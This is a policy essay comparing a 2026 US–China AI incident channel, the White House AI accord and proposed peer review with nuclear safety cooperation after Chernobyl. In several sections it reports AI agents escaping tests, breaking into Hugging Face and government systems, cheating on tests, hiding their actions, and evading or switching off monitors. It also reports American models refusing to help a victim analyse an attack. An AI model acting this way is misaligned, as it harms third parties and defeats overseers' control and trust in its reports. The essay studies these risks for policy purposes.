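The right-hand column below is based on the two September texts and on Bessent's remarks. His remarks describe what one side wants and are not wording that both sides have agreed to.

| | Notification convention, 1986 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident at a listed facility, with an actual or likely release that may cross a border and matter for safety there | "Incidents", undefined. Bessent has spoken of incidents that could affect national security and of "serious" ones |
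| Sender | The state responsible for the facility | Either government; which of them must report what is unpublished |
| Recipients | The IAEA and every state that is or may be affected | The other government; the receiving office is unpublished |
| Required content | Nature, time and, where appropriate, location of the accident, then the available data on the release | Unpublished |
| Deadline | "Forthwith", with details "promptly" | Unpublished; Bessent wants prompt warnings |
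| Military systems | Covers military reactors; reporting of weapons accidents is voluntary | Unpublished; the two militaries plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication |
| Standing body | The IAEA, with national contact points that answer at any hour | None announced; staffing is unpublished |
| Dispute settlement | Consultation, then arbitration or the International Court of Justice, which both countries have opted out of | Unpublished |

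The governments may have agreed on details that they have not made public, so the gaps do not prove that the channel lacks substance. The convention is also vaguer than it looks, because the country that would send the notification decides whether an accident requires one.

A bigger difference is that the convention created a duty, while the September texts create only a means of communication, which neither government has publicly promised to use. In this respect the channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the new channel to a Cold War "red telephone".

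A closer Cold War precedent is the agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They accepted this duty fifteen years before they had one for accidents at nuclear power stations. The agreement covered only incidents that could start a war between them, and it gave other countries no right to a warning.

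### Harm abroad or national security

The convention's trigger depends on harm to any other state, while Bessent's depends on national security. He did not say whether he meant the security of the country sending the alert, the country receiving it, or both.

If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the incident would harm another state, and both governments would surely treat it as a security matter. Either criterion would therefore call for a report.

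Now suppose the agent evades its monitors but never leaves the company's data centre, and staff stop it within an hour. Nothing has crossed the border, so a duty modelled on the convention would apply only if an escape had been likely. American officials might well decide that the incident affects national security. But they would then have a strong reason to keep it from China, because explaining how the agent evaded its monitors would reveal what the model can do and where its controls are weak.

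A faulty Chinese model that disrupted banks in Kenya would fail Bessent's test if it did no damage to American or Chinese security. Rules like those of 1986 would entitle Kenya to a warning, but the channel includes only the American and Chinese governments.

### The case that the channel is useless for safety

Critics can point to near misses. The crew at Three Mile Island needed to hear about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, an event too minor for anyone to call a matter of national security. If the channel covers only the gravest incidents, developers in one country will learn little from the other's mistakes until something has gone badly wrong.

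When officials classify an incident as a security matter, they also change who decides whether to disclose it. The decision passes to the agencies with the most to hide and the least practice in sharing information with an adversary. A rule for disclosing these incidents is unlikely to produce many disclosures, because security gives governments their best excuse to conceal them.

Much of the public discussion has been about hostile use of AI, not accidents. Stanciuc cites a Japanese press report that the American side planned to raise cyberattacks and misuse of AI agents. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two presidents had agreed to use their dialogue to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Bessent said after Shenzhen that "dangerous" Chinese models were being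 used in cyberattacks. If the channel carries mostly accusations, technical staff will have little reason to use it to admit their own failures. Nuclear reporting did not have this problem, because a reactor operator could report a leak without worrying that the other side suspected an attack.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to share research on assessing and reducing the risks of AI models, without trading concessions. Any talks on export controls would proceed separately. Although leaving chips out of the September talks fits this advice, putting AI on the agenda of trade negotiators, next to tariffs, goes against it.

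### The case that nothing else was possible

Defenders of the channel can reply that Washington would have rejected anything resembling the 1986 convention. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A treaty with a standing agency and a list of reportable systems would have been what Kratsios warned against, but officials who distrust international regulation can still accept a security hotline.

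Their better argument is that an AI accident can look like an attack. Fallout from Chernobyl could not be mistaken for an act of war, but an AI agent that entered another country's power grid by accident would leave much the same traces as government hackers. The victim would have to decide quickly whether to retaliate. It would help if the country the agent came from explained that the intrusion was an accident, what the agent was doing and how to stop it. That message concerns both safety and security, so a channel that excluded security matters could not carry it. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", which fairly describes this purpose.

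Bessent also cited national security as a reason to tell a rival more, whereas officials usually cite it to justify secrecy. The 1971 agreement had the same rationale, and it shows that adversaries can accept a duty to report even weapons accidents when silence might lead to war.

The evidence suggests that Washington would accept only this form of channel, but there is no comparable evidence for Beijing. The national security threshold was an American proposal, and neither of the September texts contains it. The Chinese text covers "AI incidents" without qualification, and Xi spoke in Shenzhen of safety risks, though the Chinese word for safety also means security. China might have accepted a broader channel, and the text may already provide for one. However, China's record of openness about AI incidents is untested here, so the broad wording does not guarantee that it will report a broad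 range of incidents.

The US–China channel and the nuclear safety cooperation that followed Chernobyl mostly serve different purposes. A security channel could stop an accident from turning into a conflict without making accidents any rarer. In the nuclear case, prevention was the job of standards, reviews and exchanges between plant operators. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. An easy way to begin would be routine test messages, like those that American and Soviet hotline operators exchanged every hour. Those messages revealed nothing about either side's weapons but confirmed that someone was there to answer.

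## Whether AI companies share the reactor operators' incentives

The US–China channel connects governments, but companies build and run most of the systems whose failures governments might report through it. Nuclear operators inspected one another's plants because an accident at any plant could make them all lose money and public support. It also helped that visitors learned few trade secrets, that insurers and regulators took the reviewers' findings seriously, and that most utilities did not compete for customers. AI developers only partly meet these conditions.

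### Who pays for one company's accident

Steinbock (2026) recounts in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* that in 2026 OpenAI's models exploited an unknown vulnerability during a cybersecurity experiment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

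The incidents had political consequences for the whole industry. Six companies signed safety commitments at the White House on 29 September, though the incidents Mascellino lists happened at only three of them. OpenAI bore most of the legal consequences and faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. Rivals might even gain from such an accident, because a customer who no longer trusts OpenAI can switch to Anthropic or Google in minutes, whereas Pennsylvania households could not switch power companies after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

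Since 1975, American law has also made reactor owners share accident losses. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every owner must contribute to a common pool. The maximum contribution is currently more than $150 million per reactor. AI companies have no such pool.

Suppose an accident costs the company responsible an amount *L* and costs every other company a fraction *s* of *L*. With five equally risky developers, the next accident is four times as likely to happen at a rival as at any given company, so rivals' accidents matter to that company as much as its own once *s* reaches 1/4. For an American utility with 4 of the country's 104 reactors, the threshold was 1/25. Fewer companies can reach an agreement more easily, but each must lose more from another's accident before it has the same reason to inspect the others. If customers switch to rivals after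 an accident, *s* can be negative.

Bhardwaj points out that when one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. This race, which had no close parallel among reactor operators, gives AI companies reason both to want common rules and to break them.

### What a visitor would learn

AI companies have tried something close to peer review once. In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Anthropic found, for example, that two of OpenAI's models were too willing to help with simulated misuse. So competitors can find faults in each other's models without visiting each other's offices. But the tests did not examine how either company trained its models or monitored them internally, which is closer to what a WANO team would look at.

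In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the same ongoing access as employees. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

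METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to late October, measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup.

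Readers cannot check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR says the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding research back. Anthropic's reason was that this information "could accelerate other AI developers".

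If Anthropic will not let competitors read this evidence, it is unlikely to let OpenAI's engineers gather it. An AI counterpart to WANO would probably have to use neutral evaluators instead, and would lose the benefit of reviewers taking good ideas back to their own companies.

METR's assessment was a particularly difficult case, however, because the speed of a company's research is among the things competitors most want to know. Reviews of safety measures may reveal less. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found several, and OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working systems. METR has done a similar exercise at Anthropic. A list of such weaknesses would be useful to an attacker but would reveal little to a competitor about how to train a better model.

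A neutral evaluator can also work with several rivals. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could publish. WANO reports all its findings to the plant's owner and publishes none of them, whereas METR's arrangement gives the public at least some findings.

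### How independent the evaluators are

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

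Some events during the assessment support this criticism. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

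METR nevertheless disagreed with its host in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it gave its expectations for future models as the reason. The timing suggests that outside review may have had some influence, but the company could have reached the same decision alone.

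*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that a good score may only mean the model learned in training to game the test. Unlike WANO's reviewers, AI evaluators often have to invent a measure and apply it during the same evaluation.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September is officially called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the subtitle "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It runs to two pages, one of them for signatures. President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. It says that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

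1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor" or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

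The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Under the voluntary accord on AI standards, each company has its own auditor, and the findings go to its own board. At INPO's yearly conference, by contrast, a chief executive has to explain a poor grade to the heads of the other utilities. Trump told reporters that the AI companies were "really going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, but the accord does not provide for that.

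### Insurers, investors and regulators

Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Steinbock asks who could stop a company from releasing a model if an auditor found it dangerous. In 1987, the federal regulator had the power to stop the Peach Bottom nuclear plant from operating.

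On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). If this group comes to oversee the accord, companies would report their mistakes to an intelligence chief. That might make them take the auditors more seriously, but it would also turn ordinary accidents into security matters.

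States and courts put some pressure on the companies. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is little money for companies of this size, but lawsuits could cost them more. Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its public share offering, Duball reports.

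The nuclear utilities' mutual insurer rewards good reviews, but no insurer yet does this for AI companies. Some insurers have moved to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Investors could create a similar incentive. AI companies need enormous sums for data centres, so a lender could demand an auditor's report as a condition of a loan. That would copy one of the most effective parts of the American nuclear system without new legislation, but only if investors feared an accident more than they feared the company falling behind its rivals.

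### Competitors and antitrust law

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell chatbots and coding tools to the same customers. A company that delays a release to fix a fault may lose sales, and one that admits a fault gives its rivals a selling point. According to a New York Times report that Duball cites, OpenAI ignored concerns that its staff had raised about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face incident.

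The companies still share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of advanced AI. This resembles WANO's exchange of incident reports, but unlike WANO, the Forum does not send teams to inspect its members. It also keeps the exchanges private, so outsiders cannot tell whether members disclose their own failures or mainly warn one another about attackers.

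Cooperation between competitors carries a legal risk that WANO's founders hardly had to consider. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work did not need to wait for one.

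The antitrust risk depends on what the companies want to do together. An agreement to slow down would limit what customers can buy, and might be illegal even if the companies had good intentions. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, and rejected the argument that competition would endanger public safety. Exchanging accident reports is much safer legally. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that properly designed sharing of information on cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law.

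In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could protect agreements that have little to do with safety, such as standards that only the largest companies can afford to meet. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan 2026) reports that smaller developers had already complained in August that the government was keeping its framework for advanced models private. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, such as the customers who brought the September suit. Guidance may be enough for incident reports and shared test methods, but a joint slowdown would probably need a law.

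### Whether Chinese developers could join

WANO included Soviet operators from the start, but all six companies that signed the White House accord are American. Within days of the signing, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the same voluntary safety commitments as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Eight months later the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on a trade blacklist, saying it had helped to modernise China's military. American companies now need a licence to send it controlled technology, though they may share anything already public.

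Distrust between the companies has also grown. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fake accounts to copy its models' abilities. The American companies then began exchanging information about such copying through the Frontier Model Forum, the closest body AI has to WANO. The Forum would need Chinese developers as members to play WANO's role, but the American companies were using it partly to defend themselves against those developers.

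WANO's regional centres are still a possible template. A Chinese evaluator could review Chinese companies and an American evaluator could review American ones. The two could compare methods and anonymous accident reports without entering laboratories in each other's countries. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can test those models without permission, though the tests do not show how the developers monitor their agents.

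### A WANO for AI

The recent accidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute all happened during tests, which is a good argument for a worldwide incident exchange. A prompt, detailed account of how one AI agent got onto the internet could show other developers which settings to check, the kind of warning that the crew at Three Mile Island never got. It need not include anything about how to train a better model, and Chinese companies could use it too.

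Full peer review is much harder to defend. Companies would have to let competitors review them or depend on evaluators whose access the companies can revoke, and a weak scheme could do harm by giving governments an excuse not to regulate. Steinbock sees the White House accord this way, as the appearance of guardrails without the burden of binding rules.

AI also changes too fast for WANO's four-year review timetable, whereas a reactor will be much the same at its next review. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's July models in November. By METR's estimate of the company's pace, Anthropic made about as much progress in those four months as it had previously made in eight.

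## Whether AI safety can be separated from military and strategic rivalry

An American company that wanted to warn a Chinese developer about a dangerous fault would need its government to see the warning as safety work rather than as help for a rival. Governments managed that distinction for reactors in 1986. The argument that they could do so again for AI has four premises:

1. *A shared danger.* A serious accident in one country could harm others, including its rivals.
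2. *A visible line.* Officials can tell the information they may share from the secrets they want to keep.
3. *Cheap first duties.* States can start with promises that cost them little.
4. *A standing body.* An organisation that the rivals already accept can host the talks and pass on the reports.

These premises make cooperation likelier but do not guarantee it, and even in 1986 they held only partly.

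Scholars have often compared AI with nuclear technology, but mostly with parts of its history other than the safety cooperation after Chernobyl. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Most deal with the invention of the bomb, deterrence, arms control or the IAEA. Another group covers safety regulation, including that of nuclear power, but is mainly about how a government should supervise domestic companies, not how rivals could warn each other.

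Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies develop it, that software is hard to monitor and that countries disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that the comparison can still supply useful concepts, show what is likely to fail and make ambitious proposals respectable. That is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but judging whether a particular arrangement would work for AI still requires asking how similar the two cases are.

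### How far the danger is shared

In one respect, AI fits the first premise better than reactors did. Distance protected the United States from Soviet fallout, but an AI agent can reach a computer on another continent in less than a second. If a very capable system escaped human control altogether, no state could be sure of avoiding harm. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that individual countries could not contain such risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

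The nuclear precedent fits AI less well on what a country gains by taking the risk. Nobody gained an advantage over a rival by running a reactor carelessly, but many governments and companies believe that being ahead in AI will bring military and economic power. Suppose a government is deciding whether to give a rival a safety technique. It gains *d* × *h*, where *d* is the reduction in the rival's yearly chance of a serious accident and *h* is the harm that accident would do to the government's own country. It loses *c*, the advantage the technique gives the rival. Sharing is worthwhile if *d* × *h* is greater than *c*.

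For advice on running a Soviet power station, *c* was close to zero. For AI it may be large, because a technique that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful. If *d* is one in a thousand and *h* is a trillion dollars, sharing is worth a billion dollars a year. An official who expects the technique to help the rival catch up by months in a race worth hundreds of billions will still refuse, while one who thinks an accident could end human civilisation will share even if *c* is very large. Much of the disagreement about cooperation is therefore about *h*, which nobody can measure.

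The benefit could also be smaller than it looks. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can increase overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

Harm from AI can also be hard to notice. In September 2026 the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, disclosed that OpenAI had told it about a "rogue AI model" that targeted the agency's statistics website more than 16,000 times between April and June (Arete News, *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N*, 2026). That is about 180 times a day, which could easily pass for ordinary traffic on a public website. The agency said the model did not disrupt the service or compromise confidential information.

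Even a victim that notices an attack may not know where it came from. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. In 1986 Swedish scientists traced the fallout to five Soviet sites in about three hours, without help from Moscow. Investigators can sometimes trace a computer attack too, but attackers can fake the evidence, whereas nobody could have faked the mixture of caesium in the Swedish air filters. A government therefore has a better chance of hiding an AI accident than a reactor accident, so it gives up more by promising to report one.

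### Whether governments saw 2026 as a shared warning

The Hugging Face incident was one of several. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had cooperated to cheat on their tests, attack outside companies and hide what they were doing. Tidy (2026) reports in *Why some experts increasingly fear AI will take over* that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic were out of control for months before anyone noticed. Ajeya Cotra, who helped write an independent report on the events, thought they felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover and doubted that another warning this clear would come in time. However, the immediate damage was limited, and others may reasonably give that more weight.

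Governments responded together to some extent. France called the Security Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at that month's UN General Assembly, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The US and China agreed on their incident channel the same week, although their talks had begun before the July attack.

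Other responses were domestic. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that American lawmakers were pushing for "kill switches", ways to shut down an AI system in an emergency. Britain was exploring the same idea. These measures could make accidents less harmful everywhere, but they do not require governments to share information with rivals.

Rivalry also shaped how people interpreted the attack. Hugging Face had analysed it with a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, because leading American models refused to help. *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026) describes fears that such refusals would drive customers to Chinese competitors. There was no similar concern after Chernobyl that Soviet radiation detectors would take customers from Western ones. But *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*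 (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that experts were also calling for more dialogue between the United States and China.

China's official position was mixed. In mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for companies to slow down, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that a Chinese lead would endanger American national security. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper AI governance. In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), Guo criticises "fear-mongering", but the phrase in Xinhua's Chinese report is closer to "spreading threat narratives".

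That is almost a textbook objection to securitization, and it could be read as a request to discuss AI as an ordinary subject. It was also convenient for a country that did not want to slow down. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. But Beijing had also published a safety framework warning that AI might show a self-accelerating trend, so it seems to have accepted part of the warning behind those calls while distrusting the people who made them.

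### Why some disasters lead to treaties

People who want an AI treaty often ask what an AI Chernobyl would look like. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy changes tend to happen when a problem that nobody can ignore coincides with a ready solution and favourable politics. International agreements also seem to need harm in several countries and broad agreement about its cause. An existing organisation helps too, because it can call a meeting before attention fades.

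Chernobyl met all these conditions fairly well. The IAEA had guidelines ready and both superpowers as members, and the fallout crossed borders and could be traced to a Soviet reactor. Three Mile Island frightened the American public but released very little radioactive material and led to no treaty. It did lead to the creation of INPO, which operators used as a model for WANO after Chernobyl, so an accident that produces no agreement can still produce an institution that is useful later.

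A sudden agreement can follow years of preparation, as the one to protect the ozone layer did. Scientists warned in 1974 that industrial chemicals could damage the layer, and industry resisted regulation for years. When researchers reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the UN's environment programme was already running negotiations, and chemical companies were working on substitutes. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later.

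Covid-19 did far more harm than Chernobyl, and the World Health Organization already existed, but the United States and China argued over where the virus came from. Governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which they adopted in 2025 without the United States. An AI accident could easily start a similar dispute over whether it was caused by a fault in the model, its users or foreign hackers.

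A few famous cases cannot establish a rule, but these fit what happened in 2026. OpenAI admitted responsibility and the victims were in several places, but the damage was slight, there was no agreed remedy, and the two leading AI powers distrusted each other. The result was a narrow channel between two governments, with no published rules.

A larger accident might produce more cooperation, but it would be reckless to wait for one. It would have to be serious enough to change governments' minds without doing irreversible harm, and governments would have to agree that nobody had caused it deliberately. If they did not agree, the accident could make them more secretive.

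### Drawing a line within one technology

The negotiators of the 1986 notification treaty could exclude weapons by listing the facilities it covered, because a reactor and a warhead are different objects. No such list can separate civilian from military AI, because the same model can help a hospital find a weakness in its computers, a criminal exploit that weakness and an army plan an attack on the same computers. The American models that refused to help Hugging Face, the victim of an attack, could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, even though their developers had tried to build a separation between good and bad uses into them.

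Hickey, whose work Hatz reviews, draws on the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles to argue that inspectors will need technical ways to tell civilian from military AI systems, or permitted systems from restricted ones. Such methods may work for a narrow system that guides a missile, but they are unlikely to work for a general model that a defence ministry and a school both rent from the same company.

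Elisabeth Röhrlich's point that governments negotiated the nuclear thresholds offers a way around the problem. The line need not run between two kinds of model, and the treaty of 1986 did not separate military from civilian facilities either, since it covered submarine reactors. Negotiators could divide information instead, according to how much it reveals about building or using a more capable system. The topics below run roughly from the least revealing to the most:

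| Topic | Fairly safe to share | Likely to reveal capability |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | How to set up a test, repeat it and score it | Secret test questions, and results for unreleased models |
| Incident reports | What happened, which safeguard failed and how staff stopped the system | Full records of what the system did, and weaknesses nobody has fixed |
| Securing model weights | General standards for guarding buildings, staff and computers | The actual layout of a company's defences |
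| Alignment research | Ways to detect deception, tried out on small or public models | Training methods that make a leading model more reliable |

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, can be hard to separate from ordinary product development. Training models on human feedback began largely as alignment research. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger without such training. A government that had shared the method with a rival to improve safety would also have helped the rival build better chatbots.

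Securing model weights raises a different difficulty, because each government may want to steal the other's models and better security would make that harder. Yet both would gain if terrorists could not steal a powerful model from either country. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), no company then reached the third of five levels on a public security scale, the level meant to stop organised cybercriminals. It would be fairly safe to discuss how to meet that level, but not to show a Chinese delegation around an American data centre.

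American scientists worked with Russian laboratories from 1994 to 2005 on protecting and monitoring weapons materials. They also started a smaller programme with China in 1994, which ended in 1999 after Americans accused China of stealing warhead designs. So safety cooperation was less strictly separated from military matters in practice than in the 1986 treaties, but work closer to weapons depended more on political trust.

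Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist whose study Hatz summarises, examined several such cases and found that the complexity of the technology mattered. Rivals can share a simple safety device by describing it, but sharing a complex one requires their engineers to work closely together, which risks exposing each side's sensitive information. By that reasoning, a checklist for isolating test computers should be easy to share, while a method that has to be adapted to a particular model should be hard to share.

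Secrecy also has drawbacks. The philosopher Toby Ord, also cited in the review, notes that Soviet spies infiltrated the wartime atomic bomb project despite its tight security. If a rival will probably learn a technique anyway, sharing it gives away less. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can damage deliberation inside governments and undermine the trust that cooperation needs.

### What a shared test would reveal

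Suppose American and Chinese evaluators want a common test of whether an AI agent will interfere with the program that monitors it. They give the agent an ordinary job, such as sorting a company's files, on an isolated computer. The monitor slows the work down, and the agent can change its settings. The evaluators repeat the task 1,000 times and count how often the agent switches the monitor off.

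A rival who reads a description of this procedure learns that the other side worries about agents evading supervision, which is public knowledge, but learns nothing about how well any particular model performs. The two sides could check that they run the test the same way, without revealing a secret model, by each trying it on a model whose weights anyone can download. If the Americans counted 30 cases of interference and the Chinese 90, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. They would have to find out whether, for example, one side had given the agent more time or scored doubtful cases differently.

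The exact tasks are more sensitive. A developer who has them can train a model to pass without making it any safer in other situations. Someone with worse intentions could use them to practise evading monitors. So each side would want to keep some tasks to itself.

Results for an unreleased model reveal even more. If an agent never interferes, it may be trustworthy, but it may also have recognised the test or been too weak to find the settings. To find out which, the rival would ask how capable the agent is, which is what its developers most want to hide. A complete record of the agent's reasoning would be even more informative, but a competitor could also use it to train its own model. Anthropic has already accused Chinese developers of using its models' answers to copy them.

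The two countries could therefore share the procedure, calibrate it on a public model and then test their best models privately. This might prevent accidents in both countries, much as the IAEA's standards give national regulators common advice to apply. But neither country could verify that the other had run the test or acted on the result. A government can accept this if it wants its rival's models to be safer, but it needs much more information if it will slow down only when it can verify that its rival is doing the same.

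### Duties that cost little

Speakers at the Security Council meeting proposed several ways to begin cooperating, according to Xinhua. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report incidents. Sam Altman wanted fast systems for reporting and classifying them, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share information about vulnerabilities. Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to assess advanced models and verify compliance.

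A common definition of a reportable incident would be the easiest of these measures to adopt and probably the most useful. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by Chinese institutions under co-leaders from Beijing and Cambridge, counts about 400 documented AI risk incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. That is over twenty a day in 2024, and many of them involved matters such as privacy and transparency. An emergency line that carried them all would be useless, so governments need a threshold. Hatz mentions a proposal by Ortega that developers decide in advance which events they must report.

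The other proposals differ in how much a government would have to give up or risk. A 1972 treaty already bans biological weapons, so a government that obeys it would give up little by promising not to use AI to develop them. Sharing news of an unfixed vulnerability is much riskier, because the rival's hackers could use it before anyone fixes it. Verifying what an advanced model can do would mean revealing capabilities, which most governments will resist.

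An early reporting duty could cover accidents that have already affected someone in another country. The victim may already hold part of the evidence, so the state or company responsible reveals less by explaining the rest. OpenAI gave the UN trade agency such an explanation without a treaty, but the agency made the matter public only in September, months after the activity had stopped. The agency called for mandatory reporting. Thorbecke also wants direct channels between companies and researchers in the two countries, which could carry warnings that officials would consider too minor for a government line.

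This duty would miss accidents that a company contains in time, although other developers could learn a lot from them. The 1986 notification convention has a similar gap. WANO partly fills that gap for reactors, but AI companies have more commercial reasons than reactor operators to keep quiet about accidents.

### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an international agency modeled on the IAEA. In Belfield's detailed version, the agency would promote research, share the benefits of AI, set safeguards and check that countries followed them. States that had not met its standards could not import the most advanced chips.

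The plan relies on chips because they are easier to count than software. A common regulatory threshold for a large training run is 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A leading chip of 2024 performed perhaps 400 trillion useful calculations a second, so a company would have needed about 32,000 of them for three months. An installation of that size is expensive and hard to hide. Belfield adds that many steps in making such chips have only one to three capable companies, whereas each type of controlled dual-use nuclear equipment has six or more manufacturers. Auditors might not have to see what a data centre is computing. In one proposal, they send randomly chosen chips a mathematical puzzle, and a late answer suggests that the chip is busy with an undeclared training run.

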